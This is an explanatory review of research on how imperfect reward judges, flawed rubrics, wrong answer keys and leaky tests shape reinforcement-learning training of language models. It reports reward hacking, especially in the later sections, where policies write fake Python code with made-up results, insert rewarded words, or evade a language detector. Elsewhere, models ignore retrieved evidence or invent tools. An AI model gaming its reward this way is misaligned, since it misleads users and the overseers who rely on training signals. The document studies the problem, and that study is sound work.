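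Concision was bound to suffer because the judge did not lower the score when an answer took longer to read. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model well, except that the scarce resource is the reader's time. The policy could write up to 2,000 tokens (word pieces), and its average answer at the end of training was probably around 1,400, so it had room to add material without removing any.

Factual correctness declined in a different way. The policy made more claims, and some of the additional ones were wrong, but individual claims did not seem to become less accurate as scores rose. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the claims in each answer and followed individual prompts through training, because hard prompts produce both lower rubric scores and more errors, which would make comparisons between prompts misleading. For a given prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain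 more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met (−0.01).

The instructions to the panel make this effect look larger. Judges are told to rate factual correctness by the number of false claims, with five or more earning the lowest rating, and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors. An answer three times as long with the same error rate will score worse. Counting errors is reasonable for a patient who might act on any of the claims, but it means that the fall of 0.85 points is not evidence that the model became less knowledgeable.

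All this evidence about the cause is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rubrics that gave more weight to errors and padding, and they had only one run for each combination of judge and field. They also link the milder decline on HealthBench questions, where overall quality fell by 0.24 points, to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That explanation doesn't work for the ratings made without a rubric, because the policy had trained on the same inclusion-heavy rubrics in both cases. The difference must come from something else, perhaps the questions themselves.

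### Factual support when only the answer counts

A reward for correct final answers does not score the reasoning or evidence behind them. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) has the kind of controlled comparison that the rubric study lacks. It compares two versions of a medical model that retrieves evidence before answering. Both were trained with GRPO, one rewarded only for correct answers and the other also for faithfulness to the evidence.

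When the reward scored only answers, correctness improved by 0.60 points and consistency by 0.78, but factual support fell by 0.43. The model was retrieving evidence and then ignoring it. A composite score of answer quality still rose from 3.42 to 3.65 because most of its components improved, so the decline was not visible in it. The model therefore took on the reward's blind spot, even though the starting policy had already learned from examples selected for faithfulness. When the reward included faithfulness, both faithfulness and accuracy rose.

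*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports a similar problem outside medicine. Large models trained only on final outcomes made more false or invented statements in their reasoning. The proposed remedy, adjusting the reward for each step according to whether the step is factual, made the reasoning more accurate without lowering the quality of the text.

Rewards for final answers can also discourage a model from admitting ignorance. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and a model's guess is right one time in five. Guessing earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. In a GRPO group that contains a correct guess, every admission of ignorance has a negative advantage. The checker doesn't assess whether the model's confidence is justified, but training still shifts the model towards guessing.

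This habit may spread beyond the tasks in training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a test by Yin and colleagues (2026) in which a model has no suitable software tool and should decline to act. After reinforcement learning on school mathematics without tools, models more often invented tools or misused irrelevant ones. The omitted reward can't be the whole explanation, because Yin and colleagues saw the same effect when they only prompted a model to reason, with no further training.

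Other studies disagree about how general the problem is. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports one finding that imitation followed by reinforcement learning reduces invented content, while either stage alone tends to increase it. But it also cites Li and Ng (2025), who found that reinforcement learning often increases invented content even after imitation. The outcome probably depends on the starting policy and on whether the training tasks reward guessing.

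Adding factuality to the reward can weaken other qualities. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that rewarding factuality alone may have unintended results in long answers. For instance, a model could make fewer mistakes by saying less. Rewarding detail as well prevents this, but a model can still fill an answer with true, detailed statements that have little to do with the question. The paper's final reward therefore combines factual precision, detail and relevance. Mahmoud and colleagues saw completeness displace accuracy and relevance, while here a reward for accuracy threatens detail and relevance. In both cases, the qualities at risk are those that compete with what the judge scores.

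### Missing criteria and reversed ones

An omission removes a reason to improve, whereas a reversed criterion gives the policy a reason to get worse. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, measured the difference by damaging rubrics on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 HealthBench conversations, using complete rubrics, rubrics with a random half of the criteria deleted, or rubrics with the sign of every criterion reversed. They then tested each policy with intact rubrics on 500 other conversations, and also on three medical tests that were not part of the training. The results are averages of three runs:

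| Training rubrics | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 | 56.3 |
| Complete | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 | 56.3 |
| Half the criteria deleted | 43.2 | 54.8 | 61.9 | 56.2 |
| Signs reversed | 4.3 | 38.2 | 61.2 | 55.8 |

When half the criteria were missing, the policy still made 69% of the gain it made with complete rubrics, finishing 8.8 points lower. When the signs were reversed, it finished far below its starting level. Adding vague or contradictory criteria lowered the score about as much as deleting criteria did, to 43.7 and 46.8 respectively.

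The covariance formula explains the contrast. Answers that meet the remaining half of a rubric tend to meet the deleted half too, so the incomplete score still pushes the policy in the right direction. Reversing the signs makes the score's covariance with the true score negative, so training pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

Random deletion is a mild form of omission, however. If a rubric about headaches loses its criterion on warning signs, a rubric about back pain may still have one, and a policy that learns to mention warning signs for back pain will probably mention them for headaches too. The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study gave little weight to the same qualities on nearly every prompt, so the policy had few opportunities to learn them from other prompts. HealthBench scores also can't measure harm to qualities that HealthBench's own rubrics neglect.

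MedQA and MedMCQA are multiple-choice medical exams, and none of the rubrics rewarded doing well on them. Exam scores barely changed in any of the runs, even when reversed rubrics ruined the policy's conversations. The model's medical knowledge was almost independent of what the judge scored.

This did not hold for every starting policy. When Zhou and colleagues used complete rubrics to train a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had not yet learned to follow instructions, its HealthBench score rose from 8.5 to 42.0, but its MedQA score fell from 55.3 to 48.2 and its MedMCQA score from 55.0 to 49.9. These two scores did not fall when they also showed the policy some of the criteria as hints while it wrote its training answers and gradually withdrew the hints, though it is unclear why this helped.

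Abilities the judge does not score can also improve. After training with hints on health conversations alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 10.6 points on a general writing test but lost 3.0 points on a test of following precise instructions.

### Reward models that cross languages

A reward model trained only on ratings of English text has no human guidance on what makes Spanish text read well. Yet *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models from one language can improve output in another, for summaries across six languages and open-ended dialogue across three. The study used both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection for summaries, but relied on best-of-N for dialogue, where reinforcement learning proved ineffective. Human judges who spoke the target language preferred the results to those of the unimproved model, in the best cases on more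 than 70% of inputs, which suggests that unscored qualities don't generally deteriorate.

A reward model trained in another language sometimes did better than one trained in the target language. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* that English reward models beat target-language ones by 3 to 4% on average on a multilingual test. They also found that policies trained with the English reward models became better at following instructions in other languages.

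Wu and colleagues suggest that the language difference protects the policy from some of the reward model's quirks. If Spanish ratings happen to be higher for answers that contain certain Spanish words, a Spanish policy can learn to use those words even where they don't improve the answer. An English reward model may be similarly biased toward certain English words, but a Spanish policy hardly ever produces those words, so training has little chance to reinforce them.

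The direct evidence for this explanation is slight. Wu and colleagues found that word counts alone accounted for 65% of the variation in reward models' scores when the models scored their own language and 63% when they scored another. English reward models may also be better for other reasons, such as more or better ratings.

The success also does not show that the quality of the Spanish had no effect on the reward models' scores. The models started from networks already trained on many languages, so they may have been able to detect clumsy text without any ratings to guide them. The human judges gave overall preferences and did not rate idiom or grammar separately, so a small loss there could have gone unnoticed beside a larger gain in content. All the languages in the study had plenty of text available. Wu and colleagues also expect weaker results on tasks where a good answer depends on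 the local culture.

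## Errors the model cannot learn to trigger

A Spanish-language policy seldom triggers the quirks of an English-language reward model, and a policy also cannot learn to trigger some of the errors a judge makes about qualities it does assess. For example, if the medical assistant's judge occasionally misreads a dose for reasons unrelated to the answer, the assistant cannot make the misreading more likely by changing how it writes the answer.

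Gupta and Joshi conclude from a survey of 58 studies that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. They call errors random if all correct answers are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that the policy can trigger may stall training or ruin the model. They compare only the direction of the results, not the size, because the studies use different models, budgets and tests.

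### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose the judge simply passes or fails each dose, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It passes a wrong dose with probability *a*, the false-positive rate, and fails a right dose with probability *b*, the false-negative rate. Right answers then score 1 − *b* on average and wrong answers score *a*. The difference is

J = (1 − *b*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

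A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes one wrong dose in five and fails one right dose in ten has a J of 0.7. Given 100 answers, half of them right, it passes 45 right ones and 10 wrong ones.

When the judge makes fresh errors each time it scores an answer, they average out, and the ideal optimum depends only on each answer's average score. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(βJ) instead of exp(β). Random errors therefore have the same effect as weaker optimization pressure. For a policy that starts with half its answers right, the share of right answers at the optimum is:

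| J | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 94% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 77% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.1 | 48% | 40% | 27% | 12% |

GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, which the errors also change. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that the errors multiply the size of the update by J times the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one. With the error rates above, the update keeps 70% of its size when half the answers are right, but only 47% when one in ten is. On a hard question, a perfect judge would fail nearly every answer, so a few false passes raise the standard deviation a lot.

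Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two real checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. These rates predict how fast the model learns only to the extent that the errors are random.

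### Above, at and below zero

Rad and colleagues build J into their simplified model of GRPO. If *p* is the share of wrong answers, then in the simplest case

rate of change of *p* = −η × (J/σ) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the noisy scores. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. When J is above zero, wrong answers eventually die out, however weak the signal. At J = 0.5, this takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge. At zero, training has no systematic effect on accuracy. Below zero, the judge passes wrong answers more often than right ones, and wrong answers take over.

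Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. They used no KL penalty and averaged the results of five runs for each setting. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
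| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction at J = 0, as the theory predicts. Above zero, the gain is roughly proportional to J. At J = 0.7, the model made 73% of the gain it made with perfect verdicts. Imperfect verdicts may therefore only delay learning, but they could also permanently lower the ceiling. The two would look the same after 1,410 steps, when Rad and colleagues stopped.

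At J = 0.3, false negatives did less damage than false positives. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast the last wrong answers disappear, but under their formulas these disappear faster with judges that make no false negatives, the opposite of what they observed. The standard deviation of the scores (σ) is a more likely reason. When about one answer in eight is right, a judge that fails 70% of right answers and every wrong one gives nearly uniform scores, with σ at about 0.19. A judge that passes every right answer and 70% of wrong ones has a σ of about 0.44. The smaller σ makes the signal more than twice as strong in the equation. The advantage is smaller in practice because most groups of eight answers scored by the first judge contain no passes and have no effect on training.

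### Training with flipped rewards

The best-known evidence that random errors average out comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, in which Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the rewards, so that every wrong answer scored 1 and every right answer scored 0. With no rewards reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, where J is 0.2, accuracy peaked at 72.02%, but at 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed.

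The small gap is less impressive than it looks, because most of the climb from 5% didn't depend on checking which answers were right. Lv and colleagues also trained the same model with a reward that ignored the answer and counted phrases such as "first, I need to". It peaked at 70.21% before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. If the phrase reward is the baseline, checking answers correctly added less than six points, and flipping 40% of the rewards removed about two thirds of that gain.

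Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on basic Python problems. They trained Qwen3 8B and drew new flips each time a problem came up. With clean rewards, the model's average score on held-out problems rose from 0.487 to 0.890. Flip rates of up to 20% lowered this final score by less than one percentage point, 30% lowered it by about two, and 40% lowered it substantially. But there were only 90 held-out problems and three to six runs per setting, so the 95% interval for the effect at 20% extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

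In both experiments, all the answers to a question had their rewards reversed together. Plesner and colleagues explain that training can still work because reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. At a flip rate *f*, the average update is therefore 1 − 2*f* times the update without flips. A group whose answers are all correct gives no training signal, whether or not its rewards are flipped.

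Errors on individual answers affect training differently from errors on whole groups. If all eight answers in a group are right and the judge fails one by accident, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and training makes it less likely. At an error rate of 10%, at least one of the eight verdicts is wrong in 57% of such groups. Lv and colleagues expected errors on individual answers to do little except slow training. Plesner and colleagues found them more harmful than errors on whole groups. At a rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.864 with verdicts flipped on individual answers, 0.891 with verdicts flipped on whole groups, and 0.900 with no flips. They had only two runs with flips on individual answers, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

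Tolerance also varies between models. When Lv and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with flips on 30% of questions, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero, although the formula predicts only slower learning at a J of 0.4. They attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning. The formula describes an average over many samples, and a policy that seldom answers correctly produces few right answers to reinforce, so random noise may dominate its updates.

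El Mansouri and colleagues found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points when they flipped verdicts on individual answers. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for the two smallest models and the harder MATH problems for the others:

| Policy | Clean rewards | *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.2 (J = 0.7) | *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.4 (J = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
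| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

The loss of 30.7 points occurred with Llama-3.2-1B at a J of 0.1. At a J of 0.3, one model lost 27 points and another almost nothing, and neither size nor model family explains the difference. J alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much a particular model will lose.

### How a delay becomes a loss

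The simplest reason slower learning can lower the final result is that the training budget is limited. If an imperfect judge halves the speed of learning and the developer stops after 1,000 steps, the model ends up about where it would have been after 500 steps with a perfect judge, and more training would close the gap.

More training doesn't help when a KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point. In the table of ideal optima above, a policy at β = 4 ends with 98% right answers under a perfect judge and 77% under a judge with a J of 0.3. The 77% is already the optimum, where the weak signal balances a penalty of unchanged strength. El Mansouri and colleagues prove the corresponding result for GRPO, that as long as J is positive, the policy ends up better than it started but strictly worse than it would with clean rewards. Weakening the penalty would restore the balance, but it would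 also give the policy more freedom to lose qualities that the judge doesn't score.

This explains part of the disagreement between the experiments. Lv and colleagues and Rad and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, while El Mansouri and colleagues used one and a fixed number of passes through the data. According to Gupta and Joshi, they also left out the usual cap on how far one step can change a probability. In a short test, restoring the cap raised accuracy under noise by about six points, so the training setup caused some of the accuracy loss.

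If the error rates are known, a developer can instead strengthen the signal by replacing each score with (score − *a*)/J, so that right answers again average 1 and wrong ones 0. Standard GRPO would cancel this change when it divides by the standard deviation, so El Mansouri and colleagues mostly used a variant without the division. For Qwen3-4B at J = 0.7, the correction raised accuracy from 39.5% to 45.2%, recovering less than half of the lost accuracy. The correction restores the average update, but individual updates still vary with the judge's random errors.

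### Wrong answer keys

Many real errors recur, so repetition doesn't average them out. A checker with a wrong answer in its key, for example, makes the same mistake every time the question comes up. If the dose judge has the same error rates as before but never changes its verdict on a particular answer, training can shift probability to the wrong answers that pass. At β = 4, the share of right answers at the ideal optimum is then 81% instead of 94%, and no amount of pressure can raise it above 82%. A real policy makes this shift only where it can learn individual questions or where the accepted wrong answers have something in common.

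When the answer key itself is wrong, every right answer fails, so *b* is 1 and J equals −*a*. J is zero if the policy never gives the listed wrong answer and negative if it sometimes does. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a bad case in which they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on data whose wrong keys were that model's own mistakes.

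The model trained with every answer key wrong scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on other competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over five tests, the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. The model also solved fewer problems than the starting policy when both had several attempts, which suggests training had narrowed the range of solutions it would try.

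Gupta and Joshi list these keys among the errors that a policy can't exploit, but that is true only in the sense that no single habit earns the reward on every question. The policy clearly did reproduce the errors on individual questions. Its average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. A negative J predicts a decline, yet the policy scored slightly above the starting policy with a single attempt per problem. An answer had to be in the right format to match any key, so the policy probably still learned the format from the wrong keys.

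Keys unrelated to the model's mistakes were no safer. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the answer key, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting policy. J is close to zero here because the model's answers almost never match the key. But in a group of 16 answers, a single chance match gets an advantage of about 3.9, so the few updates that occur are strong and arbitrary.

Zhu and Kang also checked 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries, found errors in 372 and corrected them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Adjusting for known error rates didn't reliably help, either here or with the wrong mathematics keys. Such methods assume errors are equally likely on every question, but a wrong key completely affects its own question and has no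 effect on others.

### Leaky tests

A weak set of unit tests also makes the same mistake each time, but it can do much less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares two training runs on the Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used. One run relied on the original tests, which accept some faulty programs, and the other on a larger set. Comparing the runs directly measures how much of the tests' blind spot carries over to the trained model.

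The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, with no measured change in ability on held-out problems. Gupta and Joshi also report that the reward from false positives did not grow over 800 training steps. The untrained model already produced the same faulty programs, so training seems to have selected existing mistakes rather than produced new ones. A gap in the tests for one problem is also seldom useful on another. For example, a program that sorts a list incorrectly but passes three weak tests offers no method for passing tests on handling dates.

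The leak was smaller than the extra reward suggests. In one model family, a check of every rewarded false positive found that only about half were wrong code, and the stricter tests had rejected the rest by mistake. In the same family, performance on held-out problems whose own tests were leaky improved less after training on the leaky set. This result is exploratory, but it is consistent with a blind spot that hurts performance on similar problems without lowering the average.

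Developers can find such leaks before training. For each problem, Gupta and Joshi scored 16 programs from the untrained model with both sets of tests and found that the problems this flagged were largely the ones where false positives later earned reward (rank correlation 0.80). They also report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the reward for false positives.

### "Good enough" and "destructive"

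Plesner and colleagues' title calls an imperfect verifier good enough and Zhu and Kang's calls noisy data destructive, but both can be right because they studied different errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time and reversed the verdicts for whole groups, so the correct signal outweighed the mistakes over repeated encounters with a problem. In Zhu and Kang's data, the wrong answer keys stayed the same and rewarded the mistake the model was most inclined to make. Plesner and colleagues say that their reversals do not represent lasting blind spots.

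The papers' results are also more similar than their titles. With 10% wrong keys, Zhu and Kang found an average loss of 1.5 points, which is within Plesner and colleagues' margin of error for similar rates of random flips. With 50% wrong keys, the loss on MATH-500 was a little over three points, about the same as the 3.8 points that Lv and colleagues found with 40% flips. The word "destructive" is based mainly on results with far more errors, such as the database examples, where 62% of the keys were wrong. A developer whose answer key is 90% right can expect a modest loss on tasks like these if the errors don't share a pattern that the policy can learn.

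### Why random rewards improved some models

If a reward is unrelated to the answer, J is zero and accuracy shouldn't improve. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the cap on changes in probability. The cap limits common and rare outputs differently, so even random rewards can make the model more likely to write what it already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems. Llama and OLMo2 models, which lack this habit, improved little or got worse.

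Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new test that the model can't have memorized, only correct rewards gave steady gains. The gains that Shao and colleagues reported also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition more recent than the model. A third group argues that the cap has too little effect to matter and that strong models outside the Qwen family can also gain, which would mean that the gains come from the starting model's general strength.

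These explanations are compatible, and the studies differ in prompts, models and use of the cap, so the question remains open. Memorization best explains the failure on newer tests, but it doesn't explain how a random reward brings out memorized answers.

Shao and colleagues had also reported that training on entirely incorrect answer keys worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked those keys and found that at least 16% were right, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checker failed to match an equivalent form. Removing these correct keys produced the nine-point loss. This finding doesn't explain the gains from rewards that ignore the answer altogether.

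The dispute affects much of the evidence that random errors cancel out. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. If a Qwen model can improve on a familiar test when trained with a meaningless reward, a good result under a noisy reward may be weak evidence about the judge. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that researchers include runs with random rewards and format-only rewards, use more than one model family, and test on problems published after the model.

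## Errors that follow a pattern in the answer

Suppose the medical assistant's judge checks doses written in sentences but passes any dose written in a table. If a tenth of the policy's wrong doses appear in tables, the judge passes one wrong dose in ten, the same as a judge that makes random mistakes at that rate. The two judges have different effects in training, because the first always gives a score of 1 to an answer with its dose in a table, so tables become more common. Once every answer puts its dose in a table, the judge passes every wrong dose and the score no longer depends on the dose. If the judge instead failed every right dose in a table, the policy would learn to avoid tables, and the error would disappear.

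*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error like this systematic. Unlike a random error, it depends on a property of the question or the answer, such as a word, a format or the distance from the correct value. A policy can change how often such errors occur by changing how it answers, so J, which combines the two error rates, can also change. An exploitable error is a false positive that the policy can cause in this way.

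### Arithmetic with a hidden correct checker

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors using sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because this task let them plant a known error and still measure true accuracy. A faulty judge supplied the training scores, while an exact checker scored the same answers without affecting training. The exact checker's average score is the gold reward.

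They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used four answers to each of 64 new problems. No problem came up twice, so the policy couldn't gain by memorizing answers. They then tested each policy on 500 other problems, with these results:

| Judge used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
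| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with a certain formula code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without that code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers that contain "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
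| Accepts answers that contain "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors as a delay, in which the gold reward rises more slowly but eventually reaches a similar level. This description fits Qwen3-1.7B well, but OLMo3-7B was still up to 13.5 points behind when training stopped.

### Rejections the policy can avoid

Systematic false negatives also delayed training. In one experiment, the judge rejected right answers that contained the code for starting a displayed formula, which models trained with a correct judge often use. When a group contained right answers with and without the code, only those without it were rewarded. The policy therefore stopped using the code, after which the judge made no more errors and training continued normally. Final accuracy was within half a point of that reached with a correct judge.

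In a more extreme test, the judge rejected every right answer that a language detector classified as English, which at first was nearly all of them. But when only one answer in a group of four passes, it gets an advantage of 1.73, so even rare successes strongly affect training. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B learned to repeat English words, which made the detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay than in the formula experiment.

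The exact checker scores only the number, so these runs count as successes, although a user who reads only English would disagree. The judge's error did little lasting harm to accuracy, but it damaged a quality that the gold reward doesn't measure.

A policy can avoid rejection only if the judge accepts some other form of the right answer. Egashira and colleagues note that if a judge rejects every answer in a subject, the policy gets no useful signal there and can't improve. Real mathematics checkers may come close to this on some problems. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that rule-based checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average, often because of an unexpected format. When they added a small language model to recheck rejected answers during training, Qwen2.5-7B's best average score on six mathematics tests rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. More training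 with the rules alone didn't close the gap.

### Near misses and the loss of signal

A judge that accepts any answer within 10% of the correct value would accept anything from about 71.7 to 87.6 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. At first, the policy learns to calculate more carefully because wildly wrong answers score 0, and its accuracy rises well above the starting level.

By about step 50, however, nearly all the remaining wrong answers were close enough to pass. If 98% of answers pass, all four answers in a group pass about 92% of the time, which makes every advantage in the group zero. In the other groups, training only discourages answers that are far off. Training doesn't favor 79.637 over 79.6, so the policy stops improving. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau, meaning that the gold reward rises but levels off below the level reached with a correct judge.

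Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found an error of this kind in a reference checker for mathematics. The checker allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. In Xin's tests, it accepted all 206 answers that were off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more, and none of the 1,081 when it was smaller. Xin didn't train a model with the checker, but a policy trained with it would get no extra reward for getting the last digit of a large number right.

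### Two rewarded words

A judge that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" also caused a plateau. The policy learned to begin with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. Once every answer contained the word, they all scored 1 and learning stopped. Qwen3-1.7B ended at 64.3%, about 21 points lower than with a correct judge.

Qwen3-1.7B mainly became less consistent. With 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 90.0% of problems at least once, compared with 91.0% after training with a correct judge. The gap was larger for OLMo3-7B, which solved 82.6% instead of 96.2%.

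Rewarding "python" was far more harmful. The policy learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by a made-up result. For the sum above, it gave −33.0534. The judge accepted these answers because they contained "python". In what Egashira and colleagues call a collapse, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct judge and 20.6% before training. Even with 16 attempts, it solved only 4.0% of problems.

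The reweighting formula predicts a plateau for both words. Right answers and wrong answers that contain the rewarded word both score 1, so the ratio between them should stay the same. If 20% of starting answers are right and another 10% are wrong but contain the word, strong optimization pressure should leave two thirds of answers right.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, explain why real training can depart from this prediction. Each sum has a different right answer, but writing a fake program earns full marks on every sum, so training on each problem reinforces that habit in the parameters that all prompts share. Even on a single prompt, ordinary gradient training tends to favour the more common of two answers with equal scores.

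### Conditional advantage

To find out why one word caused a plateau and the other a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured whether each word tended to occur in right or wrong answers before training. They calculated each answer's advantage using the correct scores, then averaged it over the answers containing the word to get the word's conditional advantage.

Take two problems with four answers each. If two answers to the first problem are right, right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. If only one answer to the second problem is right, it has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Suppose "Certainly" appears in one right answer to the first problem, and in the right answer and one wrong answer to the second. Its conditional advantage is

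(1 + 1.73 − 0.58) / 3 = 0.72.

If "python" appears in one wrong answer to each problem, its conditional advantage is (−1 − 0.58) / 2 = −0.79.

Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in between 5% and 15% of the starting policy's answers. Four examples show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | Learned behaviour |
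|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | repeats the prompt without answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | solves the sum without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | solves the sum with the phrase |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | solves the sum with the phrase |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause plateaus, whether they were common or rare at the start. Training reinforced them along with right answers until the judge accepted almost everything. Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, common ones caused collapse, while rare ones faded and had little effect. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" have almost the same conditional advantage, but the policy used "reason step by" about twice as often at the start.

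An answer with a rewarded phrase always scores 1, so at first the phrase has an advantage over answers without it, which might fail. This advantage shrinks as the policy gets better at sums. A rare phrase that occurs mostly in wrong answers may not spread fast enough to become dominant before the advantage disappears.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for when errors make up a growing share of the answers a judge accepts. The condition depends on two forces. One always favours the errors and strengthens as their share of accepted answers rises. The other depends on whether an update that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right answers. If the update instead favours right answers over accepted errors, the second force can outweigh the first while errors are rare, but not necessarily once they are common.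 In one of their simulations, accuracy rose throughout when errors began as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell throughout when they began as 50%.

The results for the four phrases don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary of the experiments, that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. As this product increases from −0.017 to 0.033, final accuracy rises from 2% to 89%, then falls to 72% and 68%. For a single prompt, the product equals the covariance between the phrase and the correct score, divided by the standard deviation of the score, so it indicates how a correct judge would change the use of the phrase. To predict the effect of a faulty judge, a developer has to consider conditional advantage and initial frequency separately.

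Conditional advantage also depends on the model. When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python", so the error had no effect. Rewarding "Certainly" produced a much lower plateau than before, perhaps because this model could solve many sums without starting with that word.

### A smaller tolerance that did more harm

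Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of near misses that the judge accepted, so that in each run it accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, but not both. At the start of training, this judge necessarily accepted fewer wrong answers than the full-range judge. Yet training with it produced worse policies, especially for OLMo3-7B, where training could collapse instead of plateauing.

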